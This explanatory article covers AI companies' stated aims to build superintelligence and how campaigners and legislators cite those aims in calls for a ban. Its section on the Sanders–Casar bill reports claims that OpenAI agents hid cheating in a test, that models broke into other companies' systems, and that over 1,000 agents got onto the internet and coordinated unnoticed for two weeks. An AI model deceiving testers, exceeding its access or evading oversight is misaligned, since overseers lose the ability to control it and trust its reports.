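# Superintelligence as a stated goal of AI companies, and its use in the case for a ban

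## What the companies say they are building

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. These are working definitions, and companies and researchers define both terms in different ways.

Until recently the companies spoke mostly of AGI. Since the start of 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have announced that they are working towards superintelligence. It is the only goal of Safe Superintelligence Inc., a start-up founded in 2024. Opponents believe the companies mean what they say. Some want a ban, a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence that is either permanent or lasts until set conditions are met. Others want a pause, a temporary halt to developing AI above some level of capability.

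Because these opponents quote the companies, the exact wording matters, and aims, forecasts and names are easily confused. A company states an aim when it undertakes to build superintelligence. A leader who predicts that superintelligence will arrive in the 2030s is making a forecast, which doesn't commit anyone to building it. A company uses a name such as Meta Superintelligence Labs to tell investors and recruits what it would like to be known for, but the name doesn't show what its staff do.

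### OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started with AGI as its goal. Time gives the company's long-standing definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". VentureBeat (2025) quotes a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which blurs the line between AGI and superintelligence.

On 5 January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a blog post called "Reflections" to mark ChatGPT's second anniversary. He wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence". He argued that superintelligent tools could speed up scientific discovery far beyond what people manage on their own, and so make the world much richer. He also predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" during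 2025. Two weeks later, Altman tried to dampen an online rumour that OpenAI had already reached AGI in secret, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*. He did not withdraw the aim of building superintelligence.

Altman put the goal most bluntly in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence drives change too fast for anyone to predict what comes after. Altman argues that it will feel much milder than it sounds.

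Altman argues that people quickly get used to advances in AI. They marvel that a machine can write a good paragraph, and soon they are asking when it will write a good novel. He thinks the whole transition will go this way, with each wonder becoming routine, so that progress looks vertical to anyone looking ahead and flat to anyone looking back. He says the hardest scientific insights are already in hand, from the work that led to OpenAI's models GPT-4 and o3. He expected systems that find novel insights in 2026, and perhaps robots that do tasks in the real world in 2027.

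Altman reported hearing from scientists that AI had made them two or three times more productive, and held that the most significant use of advanced AI is to speed up AI research itself. If researchers can do ten years' work in a year, or in a month, he argued, progress will be very different. He called the present stage "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", conceding that it falls well short of a system that rewrites its own code unaided. He also described other feedback loops. The money AI earns pays for more computing, and robots may in time build other robots, chip factories and data centres. As data centre construction is automated, he argued, the price of intelligence should fall towards the price of electricity.

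From this Altman drew a tentative plan. The first step is to solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Altman set a stricter standard, a robust guarantee that AI systems act towards what people "collectively really want over the long-term". He gave social media feeds as an example of failure, because their algorithms serve users' short-term wish to keep scrolling at the expense of what they would want on reflection. The second step, to be taken only after the first, is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it. Altman trusted wide access, within broad limits that society has to set, because he believed society adapts quickly and learns from its mistakes.

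Altman's prediction of a gentle transition is hard to reconcile with the speed of research he describes. People adapt to new tools over years, as in Altman's own example of how jobs changed after the industrial revolution. If a decade of research fits into a month, they will have only a month to adapt. Altman's reply is essentially a prediction that living through it will feel "impressive but manageable". Altman also did not commit to stopping if the first step failed. The order of the steps is a suggestion ("might be something like") about what the whole industry should do.

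OpenAI soon began using the word "superintelligence" in its business announcements. In September 2025 the company and the chip designer NVIDIA signed a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of computing systems, and NVIDIA intended to invest up to $100 billion. According to *OpenAI and NVIDIA Announce Strategic Partnership*, as reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the systems would train and run OpenAI's next models "on the path to deploying superintelligence".

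By the spring of 2026 the tone had shifted. Altman (2026) used "superintelligence" only once in *Our principles*, to describe the danger of a future in which a handful of companies control it and hold the power that goes with it. Altman preferred that power be decentralised among people, and gave OpenAI's goal as to "put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". The mission sentence refers to AGI. The previous June's sequence of alignment first and then access has also loosened. OpenAI now describes a process of iterative deployment, in which it releases each new level of capability and society learns to live with it before the next. Altman added that OpenAI would probably have to work with governments and other developers at times to be sure of having solved serious problems "before proceeding further". Euronews (2026) compared the principles with OpenAI's 2018 charter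 and highlighted how much of the work now falls to society. The Decoder noted that Altman's choice between a few companies and the people left out a market of many competing providers. OpenAI could give everyone access to its models and still remain at the centre.

Six weeks later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not use the word "superintelligence" in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They named three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They expect that by March 2028 AI systems, working with OpenAI's staff, may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research, and they want those systems to stay steerable and accountable to people. OpenAI had moved away from the word for a while at least, though it had written about how to govern superintelligence in 2023 and did so again in November 2026.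 It also continued the work on automated research, which Altman had expected in *The Gentle Singularity* to lead to superintelligence, and now set a date for it.

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gathered the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of June 2025 and put Alexandr Wang, until then head of the data-labelling firm Scale AI, in charge. He later gave his reasons for pursuing superintelligence in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short public letter he signed on 30 July.

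Zuckerberg wrote that he had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". His stated aim was to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone". He contrasted this with the view of unnamed others in the industry, who he said would direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output".

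Zuckerberg uses history to argue for personal superintelligence. Two hundred years ago, he wrote, 90% of people were farmers; technology freed most of their descendants to follow pursuits of their own choosing, and those individual choices produced progress in science, health and culture. He concludes that a technology that makes people more capable should go to individuals to direct as they like. He expects it to reach them through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears, and expects people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting. Meta's existing business already includes such devices and services for creating and connecting.

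Despite the contrast with the rest of the industry, Meta and OpenAI now want much the same thing on paper. Altman had called for cheap and widely available superintelligence seven weeks before Zuckerberg's letter, and by June 2026 OpenAI had promised a personal AGI for everyone and stated that "[e]ntirely automating everything is not the future we want". Zuckerberg is also vaguer than Altman about what superintelligence is. He doesn't define it in the letter, and much of what he describes a personal superintelligence doing, such as helping its owner to be a better friend, sounds like the work of a very good assistant. He spent two sentences on safety, acknowledging "novel safety concerns" and promising care over which models Meta makes open for anyone to download. He didn't explain how Meta would keep a superintelligent system under control.

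### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, left the company in May 2024 and the next month announced Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its founding statement describes a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders planned to treat safety and capabilities together, as technical problems, and to advance capabilities as fast as they could while keeping safety ahead.

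SSI's plan to sell nothing before it had built safe superintelligence was part of its safety case, because customers, release dates and rivals put pressure on a company's judgement. Fortune (2024) recalled that OpenAI had taken on a complicated structure, with a for-profit arm and capped returns for investors such as Microsoft. SSI's founders said that their investors and business model were aligned with the company's single goal from the start. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reports that Sutskever meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, and that he told Bloomberg the company's first product would be the safe superintelligence and it would "not do anything else up until then".

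Sutskever has since softened this position. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the plan was still to go straight for superintelligence, and Sutskever answered "Maybe." Sutskever still saw merit in staying out of the "rat race" but gave two reasons the plan might change. The first was that superintelligence might take a long time (Sutskever forecast 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a human and then surpasses one). The second was that there is value in people seeing the most powerful AI in use. Sutskever argued that watching a system do things changes how people behave in a way that reading an essay about future AI does not, and that governments and rival companies will take safety more seriously once they have watched. Sutskever described this as a change of mind over the past year that "may back-propagate into the plans of our company".

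Sutskever had also come to picture superintelligence as something like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, rather than a finished mind that already knows how to do every job. Such a system would learn on the job, so deployment would be part of making it, and Sutskever said that even a straight shot would involve gradual release. This is a deeper problem for the original pledge, because it leaves no finished product to hold back until it is ready. Sutskever also thought it would help if the power of the most powerful superintelligence could be capped, but admitted to not knowing how.

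In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and access to hardware that would give SSI about ten times its previous computing power. The press release repeats the founding formula of a straight shot with one goal and one product, but it does so in the standard company description at the end, where old wording tends to survive. The Patel interview, which softened that formula, took place eight months before the deal, so the press release is the more recent statement. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* wrongly places the interview in the same month as the deal.

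In August 2026, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported speculation that SSI might launch a lean model that would keep learning from each user. It also reported one commentator's warning that constant learning might change the model's nature in unexpected ways. By 14 November, SSI had released no model, product or paper in its 29 months, according to FutureSearch (2026). Sutskever has reopened the question of which route to take, but SSI has so far done what it first said it would.

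### Microsoft

Microsoft was late to adopt superintelligence as a goal, partly because its agreement with OpenAI had limited what it could do alone. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) describes how a new agreement removed those limits. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI and a co-founder of DeepMind, announced the MAI Superintelligence Team and a qualified version of the goal.

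In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defined the terms more carefully than Altman or Zuckerberg had: AGI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence goes far beyond it. Suleyman worried that such a system would keep improving because it would have an open-ended ability to learn how to learn. Its makers would therefore have to keep it aligned and contained in perpetuity, and so would every other laboratory, start-up and government with a similar system. Suleyman reported never having met anyone, developer or safety researcher, with a reassuring answer to how this could work.

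Suleyman responded by changing what Microsoft would build. "Humanist superintelligence" means very advanced AI that stays under human control, works on particular problems, tends towards a single domain and has limited autonomy. The leading example is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's medical diagnostic system, which scored 85% on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Case Challenges. By Suleyman's account, human doctors score about 20% at best and order more expensive tests. He argued that a set of specialised systems like this would be easier to align and contain than one system that can do everything.

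In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, the version of the essay published with Project Syndicate, Suleyman (2025) says Microsoft will not build "an unbounded entity with total autonomy", which is to be avoided "at all costs". Within days, Suleyman added that smarter-than-human AI that can improve itself, set its own goals or act with complete autonomy would be "very dangerous", and that nobody should ever build it. He accepted that the restrictions have drawbacks. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, and quoted Suleyman calling acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission".

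The label does not suit a machine that beats every doctor at diagnosis and can do nothing else. Such a machine is a narrow system, like a chess computer, and falls outside Suleyman's own definition of superintelligence. But the essays also promise an AI companion for everyone, which would have to be fairly general, and describe "a careful path toward" a superintelligence that is contained and shares human values. They therefore leave it unclear whether Microsoft is aiming at superintelligence in the full sense. Suleyman also granted that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster than the humanist kind, and that dealing with this would take coordination between companies and governments.

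The companies do differ on self-improvement. Suleyman says nobody should build self-improving superhuman systems. Zuckerberg presented the first signs of self-improvement as good news, and OpenAI has made an automated researcher, under human direction, its first goal.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Two of the strongest frontier AI companies, those that develop the most capable models of their time, have mostly avoided the word "superintelligence". Google DeepMind uses the term AGI. Fast Company Middle East, reporting on Google's developer conference in May 2026, described the laboratory's goal as achieving AGI, meaning AI at least on par with human thinking. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, has been consistent about this goal. When he became the laboratory's chair in August and handed its daily leadership to Koray Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis (2026) wrote, "I’ve been working towards AGI my whole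 life".

When Hassabis talks about superintelligence, he presents it as a forecast. Heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that at Davos in January 2026 he explained how such a system would go further than AGI. It could take in weather satellites as part of itself, or think in 14 dimensions, which no human could do. In May he said that humanity stands in the "foothills of the singularity", according to Semafor. He did not promise to build anything in either case. But "at least on par" sets no upper limit, and the mission he gave DeepMind in 2010, which according to Fortune was to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else", has no obvious stopping point at the human level.

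Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "powerful AI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose it in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* because he found "AGI" imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running in millions of copies at many times human speed. Such a system would be well beyond human ability, and many readers would call it superintelligence.

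Anthropic's formal statements are more restrained. In the web notice of its filing to sell shares to the public on 26 October, Anthropic (2026) describes itself as a public benefit corporation "dedicated to securing its benefits and mitigating its risks", referring to AI, without giving a level of capability it aims to reach. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing itself warns investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

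The business plan in such a filing is a better guide to a company's aims than the risk warnings, which list every danger the company can think of. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the core of Anthropic's plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. On his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He thought Anthropic played down the danger in the filing to sound like a normal company. If he is right about the plan, Anthropic is betting on the same process that Altman, in June 2025, expected to lead to superintelligence, though a list of the companies that use that word would leave Anthropic out.

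## How advocates of a ban cite the companies' goals

Campaigners for a ban quote the companies because the quotations spare them an argument. They once had to persuade people that somebody might try to build superintelligence. Now they can point to OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft, and the rest of their case takes only a few steps:

1. Leading AI companies say they aim to build superintelligence.
2. Several of the people who run AI companies signed a statement in May 2023 that AI poses a risk of extinction.
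3. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system.
4. Governments should therefore prohibit the aim itself, before any company achieves it.

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the one-sentence May 2023 statement. Its signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Sutskever, who was then still at OpenAI. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban in several countries, shows all four on its campaign page.

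The sentence contains no mention of superintelligence or call for a law. ControlAI makes the connection itself, explaining that the risk comes from the possible creation of superintelligent AI. Many signatories may have had that in mind, but of the four men, only Altman and Sutskever run companies whose stated goal is superintelligence. Advocates who use this argument tend to treat the leaders who admit the danger and those who announce the goal as one group, though the two only partly overlap.

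Company leaders' statements are also evidence that nobody knows how to control such a system. Suleyman said he had never met anyone with a reassuring answer, and Sutskever admitted that he did not know how to cap a superintelligence's power. Advocates disagree about whether the problem can be solved. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom ControlAI quotes, believes that people can never verify a system that evolves its own code or predict a mind more intelligent than theirs, which supports a permanent ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to going ahead "without any concrete plan to control it". His objection allows that someone could produce a plan, so it supports a ban that ends when the problem is solved.

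The companies' declarations also help advocates answer the old charge that superintelligence is science fiction. Advocates don't have to prove that it is possible, only that rich companies are working towards it. Meta alone expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, driven largely by AI infrastructure, according to *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But having a goal doesn't show that a company can achieve it, and companies gain from sounding close to a world-changing invention. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), reported the view that talk of doom is itself hype for the industry. If so, campaigners who repeat the companies' words are giving them free publicity. The spending makes it hard to dismiss the goal as only a slogan, though much of that spending would also make sense for a company that just wanted to sell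 better chatbots.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched the best-known call for a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement first grants that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity. It then says that many leading AI companies have "the stated goal of building superintelligence" within the next ten years, and describes this as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a broad consensus among scientists that it "will be done safely and controllably".

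In the context paragraph the companies pursue superintelligence "alongside tools", as a separate project. This lets people who like AI sign. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wanted tools that cure diseases developed rapidly, and opposed only "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". In the launch press release, Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, likewise recommended controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. (The page now carries the date 27 March 2026, five months after the launch.)

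Companies that sell chatbots today and promise superintelligence later appear to have two products, which makes the distinction between them easier to explain. In practice the two are harder to separate, because the chatbots are general-purpose models and superintelligence may come from making the same models more capable. Altman wrote of "superintelligent tools". The signatories also don't all mean the same thing by superintelligence. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt thought big tech companies meant AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertisements. A law against superintelligence as the statement describes it could fail to restrict any of that.

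The statement's signatories have varied backgrounds and politics. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama. Among the others are five Nobel laureates, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Some signatories hope that superintelligence will come eventually. Bengio spoke of what science must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence", and Russell called the statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The historian Yuval Noah Harari, however, considers superintelligence completely unnecessary.

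The number of ordinary signatures stood at 32,214 soon after the launch, and reports in November 2025 put it at over 120,000. In July 2026, however, the institute's site showed a lower total of 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The institute also released a national poll of Americans, in which 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because a person can reject unregulated development and still want American companies to build superintelligence first, under rules, and some of the 95% may have had no opinion. The 64% is better evidence of support for a conditional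 ban. Hardin leaves the sample size and the wording of the question to a separate page of results. The wording matters because people who have rarely thought about superintelligence will rely on the pollster's description of it.

The institute uses the poll to argue that the companies chose their goal without consulting anyone. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, complained that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". The companies' announcements support this, since Altman and Zuckerberg announced decisions their companies had already made. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, remembered colleagues who worried that they had to sell the public on AGI, or people would get angry and stop them from building it. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that some people at OpenAI expected the public to object.

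A reader of Mowshowitz's blog objected to requiring public buy-in, which would give the public something like a veto, and asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met such a test. Russell's defence of the statement contains an answer. Superintelligence, "according to its developers, has a significant chance to cause human extinction", whereas the makers of telephones gave no such warning about their product.

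### From a six-month pause to a named goal

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, had instead called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among those who signed, but the leading laboratories did not pause.

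In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz explained what advocates had learned from the letter. Mowshowitz had declined to sign it but was glad at first that it existed, and later decided that this was a mistake. For years afterwards, opponents used the letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as though they had all wanted to halt it in 2023. The letter would also have stopped work on the next generation of ordinary products, and it set a time period without saying what had to be true when it ended.

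A ban on superintelligence avoids both difficulties, because it applies to something companies have yet to build and the signatories replaced the deadline with conditions. The new target also matched the companies' own language. In 2023 campaigners had to describe their target by comparison with an existing model, but by October 2025 OpenAI and Meta had named superintelligence in their plans. Mowshowitz read the new request narrowly, as asking only companies building something that might plausibly be a superintelligence to stop. He noted that the statement's loudest critics expected no superintelligence for years, so by their own reckoning the ban would affect hardly anyone until then. That is less reassuring now, because when OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

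Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the statement was easy to sign because nobody had worked out what it would require. Ball argued that without worldwide enforcement, someone will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, and that such enforcement would need a global body with alarming powers. He also worried that a rule of "until proven safe" would stop research in practice. He would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply said that nobody should ever build it.

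Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are much easier to put into practice. He is right, since an inspector can see a child in a factory. But the comparison does show that people can reasonably object to a practice before drafting a law against it. Mowshowitz also rejected the choice Ball offered between an all-powerful global authority and building superintelligence at the first opportunity. He thought there must be other options, and that people would look for them only once they knew how many others shared their opposition.

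### Taking the case to legislators

ControlAI takes the argument directly to lawmakers, who could pass a ban. Its *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and that most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks. In August 2026, ControlAI listed over 125 British and over 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters. It defines superintelligent AI as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". This definition is more about power than intelligence, and readers need no technical background to follow it.

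The group relies heavily on insiders. Besides the company leaders who signed the 2023 statement, it quotes Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years. Adler says the leaders of OpenAI and other companies understand that the technology they are building could kill every human on Earth, and that they are still not on track to solve critical safety problems. Legislators who can't judge the technology themselves can learn from such testimony what insiders believe, but not whether a ban would work.

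In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked the British and American bills to growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

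### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the American bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, with no provision like the Future of Life Institute's for lifting the ban. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers two kinds of system: one defined by how its abilities compare with those of humans, and one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. They revised the comparison with humans before introducing the bill.

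The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would take effect immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has hired its staff and written its rules. After that, companies would need the department's charter to build or sell advanced AI. The department would also monitor systems for dangerous abilities, supervise their removal, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also seek international agreements against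 superintelligence and use export controls to help prevent it.

The bill thus revived the pause that campaigners had dropped from their demands in 2025. Its threshold is close to the one in the 2023 letter, judging by outside estimates of how much computing OpenAI used for GPT-4. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents had already tried to hide their cheating in a test that summer, so the bill might cover existing systems, depending on how the department read "deceive".

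The bill's sponsors use the companies' words differently from the Future of Life Institute. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted the companies' promises to stop and none of their declarations that they want superintelligence. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold the companies to these promises. This is a clever argument, because a company that has published its conditions for stopping can hardly call stopping unthinkable. Its weakness is that each company wrote its own conditions and judges for itself whether they apply. Casar answers that no other industry works by voluntary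 commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

Sanders also says that the companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control of the technology. In support, his office says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems, and that over 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated with one another for nearly two weeks before the company noticed. These are serious admissions about particular failures, but "losing control" is Sanders's summary of them.

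Sanders had collected quotations before, in his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill, introduced in March as S. 4214, would halt the construction of large data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public. Its findings, the opening section that gives the reasons for the bill, consist almost entirely of quotations from industry leaders and experts and claims about them. Most concern lost jobs. The findings include Suleyman's prediction that AI will automate most white-collar work within 18 months and Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. A second list names people who "called for regulation and reasonable pauses". It includes Hassabis and Amodei, along with their condition that others slow down as well. It also includes Altman, although his 2023 call for "some degree of coordination" was about how to build superintelligence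 safely, which makes it odd support for a pause.

The March bill's findings end with the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition but omit its sentence about the companies' stated goal of building superintelligence. That goal was not relevant to the bill, which dealt with buildings and their electricity, but by September Sanders wanted to outlaw building superintelligence.

Some employees of the companies endorsed the new bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, ‘slow it down’’* (2026), an Associated Press report, names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, who said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and spoke only for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Their statements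 show that some people working at the companies share the fear, but two named employees are too few to show how common it is.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. The Associated Press gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump told the United Nations that same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares many of the sponsors' fears, praised them but asked for "a more measured approach". Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, has a petition supporting the bill. By late November, neither the House version (H.R. 10538) nor the Senate version (S. 5493) had left committee. Democrats won Congress in that month's elections, but unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

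### "Superintelligence is arriving"

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and the head of its Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". He was responding to news from two days earlier, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, made with the company's Claude model, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Wang thought it was clear that models would become "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research", and he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field.

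Politicians responded to the post within hours. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies had to warn of catastrophe before Congress would regulate them (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). She called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Cory Booker asked Congress only to "rein in the race to recursive self-improvement" (Faisal, 2026, *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*). The conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly listed earlier warnings from people in the industry and asked how many more it would take.

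Ansari was already an original co-sponsor of the Sanders and Casar bill, so Wang didn't need to persuade her. But his post let her cite someone from the company that had promised personal superintelligence to everyone. The post supports her fear that people will lose control, but not her remedy, since Wang never called for a halt. By writing "unconstrained", he left room for self-improvement within limits. He also wanted his industry to build technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment".

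Another part of the post helps advocates more, though it got less attention. Wang criticised "a particular form of lazy thinking" in the industry, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem left is how to build it safely. Anyone who believes that will see a ban as futile. After the backlash, Wang repeated that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model. He and Ansari agree that people can still choose a different path, but Wang wants the companies to make that choice, while Ansari wants Congress to make it.

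## How company leaders have answered calls for a pause or a ban

Company leaders have changed their answers a good deal since campaigners first called for a pause in 2023. That year, OpenAI's leaders argued that trying to stop superintelligence would itself be dangerous. By November 2026, they were proposing limits on its intelligence. Leaders of other companies have offered to stop if everyone else does, or to slow down. Zuckerberg thinks each company can manage its own safety.

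### Stopping would be riskier than building

Altman first replied to the March 2023 pause letter that April, when he told an audience at MIT that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. OpenAI gave a fuller answer on 22 May in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields and produce as much as one of today's largest corporations.

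OpenAI's leaders gave two reasons for building superintelligence despite the risks. They believed that it would lead to a much better world, and that stopping its development would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that the cost of building it falls every year while the number of builders rises, so stopping them all would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work.

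OpenAI's second reason fits poorly with its own proposal. It wanted an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment, and it could find these projects by tracking their use of computing and energy. An authority with these powers could also enforce a ban on large projects. If superintelligence becomes cheap enough for small groups to build in secret, they will evade the safety standards as easily as they would evade a ban. OpenAI's argument still has some force, because a company allowed to continue under inspection has less reason to hide its work than one that must stop.

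The three men also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year. They wanted models well below the threshold to stay free of licences and audits, much as the Future of Life Institute later exempted AI tools from its ban.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team under Sutskever, with 20% of the company's computing power and four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira disagreed with this approach in a reply titled *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. Sutskever left the company ten months into the four-year project.

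### Refusing to sign

No head of a leading AI company signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but in doing so they agreed only that the risk deserved priority. Signing the new statement would have meant supporting a ban on something that OpenAI, at least, had announced it was building.

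OpenAI had served a subpoena on the institute that month, which the institute called retaliation for its campaign for AI oversight. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was suspicious about who was funding several non-profits that had criticised its corporate restructuring. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI over that restructuring, had given the institute money, so the suspicion had some basis, but who funds the institute has no bearing on whether a ban is a good idea.

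### Stopping if everyone else does

In January 2026 Hassabis said at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei made a similar offer in February, provided that others also slowed down.

These offers were easy to make because neither man expected anyone to take them up soon. They still matter to the case for a ban, because a leader who would stop if everyone else did has no objection in principle to stopping. A law would meet much of that condition by binding every company in a country at once, and a treaty could meet the rest.

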